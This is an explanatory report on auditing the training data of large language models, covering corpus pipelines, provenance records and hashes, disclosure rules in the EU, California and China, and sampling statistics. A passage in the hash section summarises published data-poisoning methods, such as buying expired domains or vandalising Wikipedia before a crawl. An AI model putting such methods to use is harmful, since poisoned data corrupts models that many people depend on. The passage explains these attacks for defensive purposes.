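# What can be shown about the training data of large language models: provenance, sampling, contamination tests, membership inference and process assurance

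## What does it mean to show something about training data?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, its training corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) to predict each next token a little better. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The languages a model handles, the facts it gets right and the passages it can recite all depend heavily on the corpus. Many people therefore make claims or ask questions about what the corpus contains, though hardly any of them has read more than a small fraction of it. Developers say that they removed private information, regulators ask where the text came from, novelists suspect that their books are in it, and safety assessors want to know whether the model saw their test questions during training.

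### How a corpus comes about

Most of the raw material is web pages, collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves every page it reaches. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages that the research group Epoch AI estimates to contain hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. Developers then process the pages in different ways, and few describe fully what they do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest accounts, with document counts for most of the steps. The process began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots.

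A saved web page is mostly code, menus and advertising, so an extraction program has to pick out the main text. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text files, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, reports using the raw records instead because these files contain leftover menu text and boilerplate. A later search of the corpus will not find text that the extractor dropped.

The Olmo team next filtered the pages by simple rules, discarding those that came from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or were not in English. This removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. The team then compared fingerprints of whole texts to find exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, and removing them left 12.8 billion. A looser comparison caught near-copies, such as one article on two sites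 with different headers, and left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long repeated passages, about 14% of the text, and left 9.7 billion documents. Another team can start from the same archive and produce a quite different set of documents. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies first, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies its blocklist, which leaves 39.1 billion before further selection.

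Classifiers then sort the remaining text. The Olmo team's classifiers assigned each web page to one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality levels. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model with a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, engineers fine-tuned language models to filter for quality. Developers use the labels to decide how much of each kind of text the model will see, a step called mixing. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, predicted from their scores which mixture would work best, repeated the best web pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. This turned a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens into a training mix of 5.93 trillion.

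Those totals depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens and adds that the same text would exceed 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers in its comparison. So two developers who both report "12 trillion tokens" may have used quite different amounts of text.

A growing share of training text is synthetic rather than collected from the web. A model writes or rewrites it, usually from a seed such as an encyclopedia article. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities turned some 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, and trained small models only on those tokens. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in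 its pretraining corpus are synthetic.

Training runs in stages, each with its own data. Pretraining uses the bulk of the corpus and takes most of the computing power. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen selection. Fine-tuning, or post-training, then turns the model into an assistant using example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the results. The largest K2-Horizon model used 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in mid-training, and another 330 billion in example conversations and task records. In reinforcement learning the model also learns from its own attempts, so some of the text it learns from is generated only during training.

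### Why nobody reads it

From here on, the running example is an imaginary corpus of 10 billion documents and 10 trillion tokens, an average of 1,000 tokens per document. The Olmo pool is close to this size, with 9.97 billion documents counting web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. So is the corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), with about 10.6 trillion tokens. The imaginary corpus is not especially large by current standards, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion tokens for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

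Reading the whole running corpus would take one person roughly 60,000 years without a break, if a token is about three-quarters of a word and the corpus therefore holds 7.5 trillion words. This estimate uses the average speed at which adults silently read English non-fiction, which Brysbaert (2019) put at 238 words a minute after pooling 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* At 2,000 working hours a year, the reading would take one person about 260,000 years, or a thousand full-time readers 260 years. In three months, one full-time reader would finish around 10,000 documents, or one in a million.

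Computers can process an entire training corpus. The K2 Team ran classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents and gave each one a quality tier, a topic and a format. But somebody still has to find out how often these labels are wrong and what they mean. Three classifiers scored each document's quality and the highest score set its tier, so a document could count as high quality because a single classifier gave it a high score.

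### What people claim

Claims about training data fall into six broad kinds. Each claim needs a population (the items it covers), a property (what should be true of those items) and a threshold (how many of them it must be true of). The examples below all concern the running corpus.

| Kind of claim | Example | Population | Property | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and licence | All the code came from permissively licensed repositories | Every code file | The licence at the source allowed reuse | 100% |
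| Composition | At least 5% of the text is Spanish | Every token | It sits in a Spanish document | 5% |
| Absence | None of a certain novelist's work is in it | Every document | It contains 50 or more consecutive words from her books | Zero |
| Quality | The web pages are mostly reliable | Every web page | A subject expert finds no serious error | 90% |
| Non-overlap with tests | The model never saw the exam | Every pairing of a document with a test question | The document contains the question or a close variant | Zero |
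| Identity | This corpus made this model | All text used in any training stage | It belongs to the stated corpus, and nothing in the corpus went unused | 100% |

The share of each type of data depends on the population measured. Code makes up about 1.5% of the tokens in the Olmo pool but 6.9% of the tokens in the mix that the model trained on, because the mixing step repeated it. Someone who examines the pool and reports on "the training data" will understate the share of code by a factor of more than four. The share also depends on the unit, since academic PDFs account for about 1% of the documents in that pool and about 10% of the tokens.

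Measured quality also depends on the unit. The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic mathematics against reference answers or run most of its synthetic code, reasoning that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. Such a solution is a failure when counted by document, even though nearly all of its tokens are fine. Both counts are legitimate, so a developer's claim that data is "90% correct" is hard to interpret unless it names the unit.

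Take the vaguest claim in circulation, "the data is clean". It might mean free of spam, of duplicates, of test questions or of personal information. Suppose it means the last. Ettinger and colleagues had to settle what that covers when they filtered their academic PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement can both give a person's name and employer, yet only the bank statement has no business in a training corpus. They therefore asked whether the type of document was intended for the public. With that rule, the claim about the running corpus could become:

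*Of the 10 billion documents that went into pretraining, at most one in 100,000 is a private record linking a named person to medical, employment or location details, as judged by two trained readers following a written guide.*

Evidence can count against this claim. But the corpus could contain up to 100,000 such records and the claim would still be true, an uncomfortable consequence that calling the corpus "clean" obscured. How many documents the two readers would have to check is a sampling question, answered in a later section.

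Most developers do not make claims this specific. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of criteria. Of the 41, 37 met the criterion for data size, three met the criterion for the breakdown by subject area, and two met the criterion for the breakdown by language.

### Evidence, and who can get it

Evidence for or against the private-records claim could come from three sources. The most direct is the data itself. People can read a sample, a program can search every document for patterns such as account numbers, and a classifier can flag suspicious pages. This content-based evidence is only as reliable as the match between the files examined and the files the model trained on.

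Process-based evidence concerns how the data was produced: which sites the crawler visited, what the privacy filter was supposed to remove, how it performed on documents with known answers, and whether the logs record it running on all the data. Engineers in safety-critical fields rely on this kind of evidence. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) argue in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that assurance for a machine-learning component must come from understanding the process that produced it, starting with how data is collected and prepared. It is still disputed whether process-based evidence can substitute for examining a corpus too large to read.

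Model-based evidence comes from the finished model. If somebody types the first half of a private record and the model correctly supplies the second half, the record was probably in the training data. Subtler methods compare how well the model predicts a suspect text with how well it predicts texts that cannot have been in its training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) separates three questions these methods can address: whether the developer used a particular document, whether it used a collection as a whole, and which members of a suspect collection it used. Answering one does not answer the others, so a publisher might have good evidence that a model trained on its catalogue without being able to identify any particular book that was used.

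The evidence someone can gather about training data depends on what they have access to. The developer has the data, code, logs and weights, but still doesn't know everything about the data. For example, the Olmo team took part of its extracted web text from an earlier project, DCLM, and its source code from another, Stack-Edu, so it relies on other people's records for those portions.

An auditor with access to the data can produce content-based evidence and check the developer's account of the process, but has to trust that the files provided are the ones used in training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, a category that also includes code, documentation and internal test results. Providing the right files can be difficult even for an open developer. For example, the training mixes that the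 Olmo team released are reconstructions of what its training runs sampled.

An outsider with a model's weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, has what Casper and colleagues call white-box access. They can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text, inspect its internal activity and train it further, but none of this gives them access to the training corpus. In Casper and colleagues' table of audit techniques, evaluating the data requires outside-the-box access, which even full access to the model does not replace. An outsider with only an interface can send prompts and read replies, which is black-box access. If the replies include probabilities, this counts as a form of grey-box access. Apart from what the developer publishes, both kinds of outsider must rely on model-based evidence.

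An auditor who knew everything about a model's training data would not know from that alone how the model behaves. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm.

### Presence and absence

The novelist can show that a chapter of her book is in the example corpus by finding it in one of the ten billion documents. To show that the chapter is absent, she would have to check all of them for every form it might take. A search for her exact sentences can show that those sentences do not occur in the files searched, but it will miss a translation, a close paraphrase or a scan with misread letters.

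It also matters what she searches for. Her chapter could be in a corpus even if her website is not among the recorded addresses. When the Olmo team found a cluster of near-identical pages, it kept the one with the latest crawl date, whichever site it came from. A corpus deduplicated this way could contain her chapter under the address of a site that copied it, with her own page removed as a duplicate.

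Some claimants have a harder task than others. A rights holder usually needs to show presence, and one good find is enough. A developer who says that the corpus contains no test questions, or a safety assessor who wants it free of some dangerous material, needs to show absence. In practice, they usually have to settle for showing low prevalence, meaning that only a small share of documents have the property. In the running example's corpus, "fewer than one in a million" could still mean nearly 10,000 documents.

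The same imbalance affects evidence from the model. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, although the source may have been a page that quoted the book rather than the book itself. Failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that it was absent, because prompts cannot extract most of the text a model was trained on. Documentation needs the same care. Ul Islam and Zaman scored a release zero on a criterion when its documentation was insufficient, without inferring that the developer had skipped the step. None of the 41 releases met their criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests, but this does not show how much overlap there was or how many developers had checked for it.

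## What do provenance records and public disclosures establish?

Developers describe their training data in internal records, which can cover every document, and in public disclosures, which usually run to a few pages. Both are mostly the developer's own statements. Outsiders can check some of these against evidence the developer does not control, but have to trust the developer on the rest.

### The record of one document

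Suppose the crawler for the running corpus fetches a page with a rye bread recipe. A good record of that page has six parts.

| Part | What the developer stores |
|---|---|
| Source address | The address the crawler requested, and the one it reached after any redirects |
| Fetch time | The date and time of the download, with the server's reply |
| Content hash | A short fingerprint computed from the exact bytes received |
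| Licence | Any licence notice on the page, the site's instructions to crawlers on that day, or the contract under which the developer bought the text |
| Transformations | Every program that processed the page, its version and settings, and a hash of the text before and after |
| Manifest entry | The hash of the final text and its place in the finished dataset |

Common Crawl's raw files record the address, fetch time and a hash for each page, so a developer who starts from them already has half of the information in the table. This information is easy to lose later, when programs extract the page's text and merge it with other collections.

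The transformations take the most work to record. One program might reduce the recipe page to 600 words, and another might then cut a repeated cookie notice. The hash of each step's output should equal the hash of the next step's input, forming a chain that engineers call the data's lineage. An auditor who has the raw pages and the code can rerun a step on a few thousand documents and compare the hashes. Matching hashes are good evidence that the recorded program produced the recorded text. The test works only for steps that always give the same output for the same input, which a classifier may not do because its scores can differ slightly on different hardware.

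To check a claim about filtering, the auditor also needs records of what the filters removed. The Olmo pipeline removed about 25 web documents for every one it kept. If the developer had discarded the novelist's own page as a duplicate of a copy elsewhere, only the record of the discarded page would show that the crawler had visited her site.

The manifest is the list that fixes the final dataset. With the common hash function SHA-256, each hash is 32 bytes, so the manifest for the running corpus would need at least 320 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of the text. The developer can also condense the list into a single hash using a structure called a Merkle tree. A program hashes the documents' hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, which takes 34 rounds for ten billion documents. After the developer publishes that last hash, nobody can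 swap, add or remove a document without changing it. To show an auditor that the recipe is in the dataset, the developer hands over the recipe and 34 hashes, which total about a kilobyte, and the auditor recomputes the published value without needing to see any other document.

### What a hash proves

A matching hash shows that a file is identical, byte for byte, to one hashed earlier. If the earlier hash has a trustworthy date, for example because it appeared in a newspaper or public log, the match also shows that the file existed by then. It does not show where the file came from, whether its contents are true, whether anyone had permission to copy it, or whether a model trained on it. Changing one comma in a document gives a completely different hash, so hashes of whole documents are useless for finding near-copies.

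These limits matter when a web page changes between indexing and download. Some curators distribute a dataset as a list of addresses and leave each user to download the content, so a developer who uses the list in June may get different content from what the curator saw in January. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could exploit this gap by buying expired domain names and putting new content at the old addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. The same method would work on a list of text pages.

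Whether a hash helps here depends on who computed it and when. If the curator stored one in January and the page changed before the developer downloaded it in June, the hashes will not match. The developer will know that the page changed, but not whether an attacker replaced it or the owner updated the footer. Many pages carry dates, advertisements or comment counts that change constantly, so a developer who discards every mismatched page will lose a lot of harmless text.

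If the developer first computed the hash in June, that hash would match the attacker's page from then on. The record would be accurate, since the content did come from that address at that time, and it would mislead only a reader who took the address as a guarantee of the content.

An archive such as Common Crawl avoids part of the problem because every user downloads the same bytes. But someone could tamper with a page shortly before the crawler arrives. Carlini and colleagues described an attacker who edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the bad text enters the archive before volunteers can remove it. The archive's hashes would also be correct for the vandalised page.

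### Documentation and signatures

Organisations that use a dataset made elsewhere depend on what its creators wrote down. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions about why the creators made it, what it contains, and how they collected and cleaned it. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, records some of this information in machine-readable form, including the licence and a hash for each file. A program can use the hash to confirm that a downloaded file is the one the creator described. Neither a datasheet nor a Croissant file lets the reader test whether the creator's description is true.

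A digital signature adds evidence of who made the description. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body best known for its labels on photographs and videos, covers training data in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The publisher of a dataset creates a manifest that includes the dataset's hash, then signs the manifest with a private key. The manifest goes into a separate "sidecar" file that points to the data, because a text dataset cannot carry it inside the file as a photograph can.

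A model's manifest can list the training dataset as an "ingredient", together with the dataset's hash. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. The manifest for each intermediate version saved during training can list the previous version and the dataset, so a user can trace a released model back through its history.

C2PA designed this signing scheme mainly to detect tampering, such as when an attacker adds harmful examples to a dataset after its publisher has signed it. It offers much less protection against a dishonest signer. A developer could list a carefully licensed dataset as the ingredient and train on something else, and the signature would still be valid, because it shows only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the truth came out, the developer would find it hard to deny having made the false statement. Linking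 the data to the model's weights requires a different kind of protocol, which a later section covers.

### Licences

Licence information often goes wrong as people copy and combine datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Its paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), reports that widely used hosting sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. A developer who accurately copied a licence label from such a site would therefore quite likely have recorded the wrong licence.

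Permissions also change over time. Many sites specify which pages crawlers may fetch in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions had spread rapidly within a year. By 2024 these restrictions fully covered about 5% of the tokens in C4, a public web corpus from 2019, and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Today's robots.txt is therefore weak evidence of what a crawler was allowed to do in 2022. To support a claim about permission, the developer needs a copy of the file as it stood on the day of the fetch.

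### Source metadata under China's standard

China has a national standard for records of this kind, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). The standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. It applies to developers assessing themselves and to outside assessors.

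Under the standard, a developer records the address of every website it collects from. For data from another organisation, it records the dataset's name and the organisation, and keeps the contract or licence. For data from users, it records their authorisation, the service they used and an identifier for each user. This information also has to appear in the metadata of individual samples, so the recipe's metadata would include the address of its page. Training batches also need identifiers to make the data traceable.

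An assessor draws at least 1,000 processed samples for each type of source and checks that the metadata includes the required details. The 2024 draft, which appears in English in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), set the minimum at 100 samples. But the draft also required assessors to compare sampled web text with the recorded addresses, and the final version does not. Read literally, a sample with the wrong address would pass the final test. The comparison would have been awkward, since many pages have changed or disappeared by the time an assessor looks. Assessors also sample the content for illegal and harmful material, which the standard defines mainly by a list of 29 safety risks in a companion standard, GB/T 45654.

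### The European public summary

Outsiders rarely see records at this level of detail, but the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models include the large language models behind chatbots. The obligation covers open-source models and every stage of training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a three-section form for the summary.

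The general information section names the developer and the model, and gives the data's languages, latest collection date and approximate size. For text, the developer reports the size by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousand-fold range, and the top one has no upper limit. Maynard, who compares these summaries on a personal blog, found that the top box was ticked for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and also for an open model with only three billion parameters.

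A second section lists the sources. Developers have to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of that type, such as text or images. For material licensed from rights holders, they only have to disclose that licences exist and which types of data these cover. They name other private datasets if the public already knows about them, and otherwise describe them in general terms. They also answer questions about user data and any models that generated synthetic data. The last section covers how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal material.

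For pages that the developer crawled, the template requires a list of the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. If the developer of the running corpus had crawled 40 million domains, it would have to list 4 million of them. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a small company with the same crawl would have to list only 1,000. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

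A larger gap is that the list covers only pages crawled by the developer or on its behalf, and Common Crawl counts as a public dataset under the template. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl could name Common Crawl, describe in general terms how it chose the pages, and list no domains. The novelist would then learn only that her website might be in the training data.

The Commission presents these limits as a compromise with trade secrecy. It did not want developers to reveal the exact mix of their data, and it reads the word "summary" in the law as ruling out a list of individual works. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can check whether a developer has completed the form properly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the data.

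The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by restricting a model's access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

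### What developers have published

Few developers published a summary in the first months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched widely and had found five by 12 January 2026. One of the five, a document for Microsoft's Phi-4, followed the template's structure but was not labelled as a public summary. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future notes in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published short descriptions of their training data with new models, but in far less detail than the template requires.

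Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 questions, giving full, half or no credit for each and weighting the important ones more heavily. They averaged the results into a transparency score, for how clear and complete the information is, and a usefulness score, for how easily people can find and understand it. Apertus, a Swiss open model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The summaries for SmolLM3, Bielik and Bria 3.2 scored between 82% and 88% for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Its document answered a question about public data by stating that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

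These scores measure how well a developer filled in the template. The template requires little information about licensed data, and Bria's summary, which describes training only on such data, received full marks for transparency on private data. The evaluators had only the documents and could not compare them with the training data, so even a perfect score would not show that a summary was true.

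The large developers began to publish as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has the date 29 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) the date 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the group in Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, now lists 80 summaries, 16 of them still awaiting a grade. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the group could find none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of its grades are:

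| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

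OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows roughly what a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness mean. OpenAI discloses that it trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, that it collected some data as late as August 2026, and that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generated some of the synthetic data. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. The template requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI gives one sentence about kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". OpenAI adds a third box, marked "Other", to the question about whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, and writes that it enters into broad partnerships.

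A rights holder could do little with this. The summary does name OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and states that OpenAI designed it to obey robots.txt. OpenAI publishes GPTBot's network addresses, so a site owner can look for them in the server's logs. The logs could show that GPTBot fetched a page, but not that the page passed filtering and was used in training.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models that the law classes as posing systemic risk received additional questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Official requests can cover internal records that the public never sees, and the AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.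 The fines give developers a reason to answer truthfully, but officials still need a way to check whether a list of datasets is complete.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California has a similar law, AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop each system, covering twelve points. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law doesn't prescribe a form or require a list of domains, so a developer can comply with a vaguer document than the European template requires.

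xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in late 2025. As Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains, the company argues that its choice of datasets gives it a competitive advantage precisely because nobody else knows it, so that compulsory disclosure destroys a trade secret. It also objects on free-speech grounds to being made to publish the information. The district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. A ruling for xAI could threaten transparency laws elsewhere in the United States.

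The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law. In July it told the appeals court that rules requiring accurate facts about a commercial product deserve a more relaxed constitutional test, and that xAI had not shown an undue burden (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Institute lists the appeal as still at the briefing stage.

The risk to trade secrets depends on how much detail the law requires. Competitors could learn something from a list of named datasets with their proportions, but much less from a statement that the data includes "publicly available web content". Rights holders need the same detail, so a court or regulator that protects it as a trade secret also limits what rights holders can find out.

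### Disclosure from one release to the next

Developers do not necessarily disclose more as their models mature. The October 2026 audit by Ul Islam and Zaman scored its 41 model releases on 24 pretraining indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring scheme run by Stanford researchers. The average was 8.90 out of 24. The 14 releases that came with training code and data resources averaged 16.07, and the 27 that came only with weights averaged 5.19. Much of this difference follows from the grouping itself, since publishing code and data earns points. The audit covered no closed models such as GPT or Claude.

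Ul Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases within ten model families. In 24 comparisons, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Releases lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first three releases to 5, then 4, then 3. For Llama 1, Meta named the data sources and gave each one's share of the training mix, but its reports on later Llama models contain no equivalent breakdown. The total score can stay the same even when individual indicators change. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, although Olmo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others.

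An older report earned credit only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so a developer could lose an indicator without withdrawing a document or changing its practice. Readers still cannot rely on the Llama 1 breakdown for a later Llama model, because the sources may have changed.

No release received credit for giving outsiders access to the data or for reporting test overlap. This partly reflects strict criteria. Olmo's developer publishes training data, and several teams report overlap for selected tests, but neither was enough to earn credit. In their *Recommendations* (2026) on the European summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that developers keep a version history, which would at least show readers what had changed, and that the AI Office host every summary on one website.

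### Where the evidence depends on the developer's word

An auditor can check some claims about origin without relying on the developer's word. If the record lists a particular Common Crawl snapshot as the source of the rye bread recipe, the auditor can fetch the same page from Common Crawl and compare the hashes. A match shows that the content was in the archive under that address and date. For a page from the developer's own crawl, the site owner's logs or an independent web archive may help, but often neither will exist. If the developer bought the text, the auditor can ask the seller for its copy of the contract.

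A fetch time is good evidence that a text existed by then, but the text may be decades older or a recent copy of something old. The developer's clock is the only evidence for the fetch time unless an outside archive or a published hash confirms it.

A claim about licences is harder to settle because a record can show that a site displayed a certain licence on a certain day, but not that the person who posted the text had the right to grant it. If somebody uploaded the novelist's book under a free licence without permission, a developer could accurately record the address, date and licence even though the licence was invalid.

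A manifest covers only what the developer chose to record, and nothing in it shows that it is complete. If a developer trained on ten billion recorded documents and an unrecorded collection of pirated books, every hash in the manifest would still match, every signature would verify, and the public summary could look the same. An auditor might find evidence of the books elsewhere, such as in storage logs, purchase records or a whistleblower's account.

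## What can a sample reveal about a corpus?

Records can show where documents came from, but an auditor has to read some of the documents to find out what they contain. A complete manifest makes a fair selection possible because it gives every document a number. For the report's example corpus of ten billion documents, the auditor can use a program to pick 4,000 numbers at random, and the developer can hand over the matching documents with the hashes that tie them to the manifest. The auditor should pick the numbers only after the developer has published the manifest's final hash, because a developer who knew them earlier could clean up only those 4,000 documents.

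### Precision and the size of the corpus

Suppose that 5% of the documents are in Spanish. Each random draw then has a 5% chance of producing a Spanish document, whether the corpus holds a million documents or ten billion. The share in the sample will differ somewhat from the true share by chance. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true share and n is the number of documents in the sample. For a share of 5% and a sample of 4,000, it is 0.34 percentage points. About 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the truth, so nearly every auditor would report a figure between 4.3% and 5.7%. Halving that margin takes four times as many documents.

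The size of the corpus, N, affects the standard error only because the auditor never draws the same document twice. This multiplies the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), which is 0.998 for a corpus of a million documents and 0.9999998 for ten billion. A sample of 4,000 therefore describes the larger corpus almost exactly as well as the smaller one. But the same percentage-point error covers more documents in a larger corpus, and 0.34 points of the running corpus is 34 million documents.

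### A sample with no failures

Suppose now that two readers look for private records in 4,000 random documents and find none. Call a document with the unwanted property a failure, and let p again be its true share. One random document is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

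(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. For a sample of 4,000 documents, the bound is 0.075%, so the example corpus could still contain up to 7.5 million private records.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such research, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. The two readers' thoroughness matters too, because if they overlook half of the private records they see, the bound doubles to 0.15%.

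The claim about private records in the opening section set a limit of one in 100,000. To support it, the readers would need a sample of 300,000 documents with no private records, and each reader would take nearly eight years to read them at average speed. If the sample contained one private record, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and they would need about 474,000 documents with no others. Even if the claim were true, the sample could easily fail to support it. If the true rate were one in 200,000, half the limit, a sample of 300,000 would be free of private records only 22% of the time. Finding items much rarer than this requires searching the whole corpus, which the next section covers.

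### Choosing which documents to draw

A simple random sample contains few examples of anything uncommon. If academic PDFs make up 1% of the documents, as in the Olmo pool, a sample of 4,000 will include around 40 of them. Even if all 40 were clean, failures could still affect up to 7% of the PDFs. An auditor who cares about PDFs can divide the corpus into strata, which are groups identified in the records, and sample each separately. If 1,000 sampled PDFs were all clean, the bound for that group would fall to 0.3%. To estimate the failure rate for the whole corpus, the auditor must then weight each stratum by its share of the corpus.

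A classifier can also steer the readers towards suspicious documents without biasing the result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for posts that break its rules. Posts with higher risk scores are more likely to be selected, but every post has some chance. Pinterest then divides each result by the post's chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be selected counts for a tenth as much. A few posts with very large weights can dominate the estimate, so the company tracks an "effective sample size", the number of equally weighted posts that would give similar precision.

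Sampling from only a few files is convenient, but it can reduce precision much further. Developers store a corpus in thousands of files, and an auditor might open 40 of them and read 100 documents in each. If each file holds pages from only a few websites, its documents will resemble one another. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of documents per cluster and r is the correlation between documents in the same cluster. With 100 documents per file and a correlation of only 0.1, the 4,000 documents give about the same precision as 367 independent ones.

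The auditor also has to decide what to count. Sampling domains at random gives mostly small sites, while sampling documents favours domains with many pages. Sampling token positions and reading the documents around them favours long texts. Dobi and colleagues count views instead of posts, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. An auditor of a training corpus can similarly weight each document by how many times it appears during training, which matters when a developer repeats its best pages.

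### China's sampling rules

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, makes sampling part of China's requirements for public generative AI services. It also supports official filing and registration, mainly for services that can shape public opinion. It took effect on the same day as its companion, the source-metadata standard described earlier.

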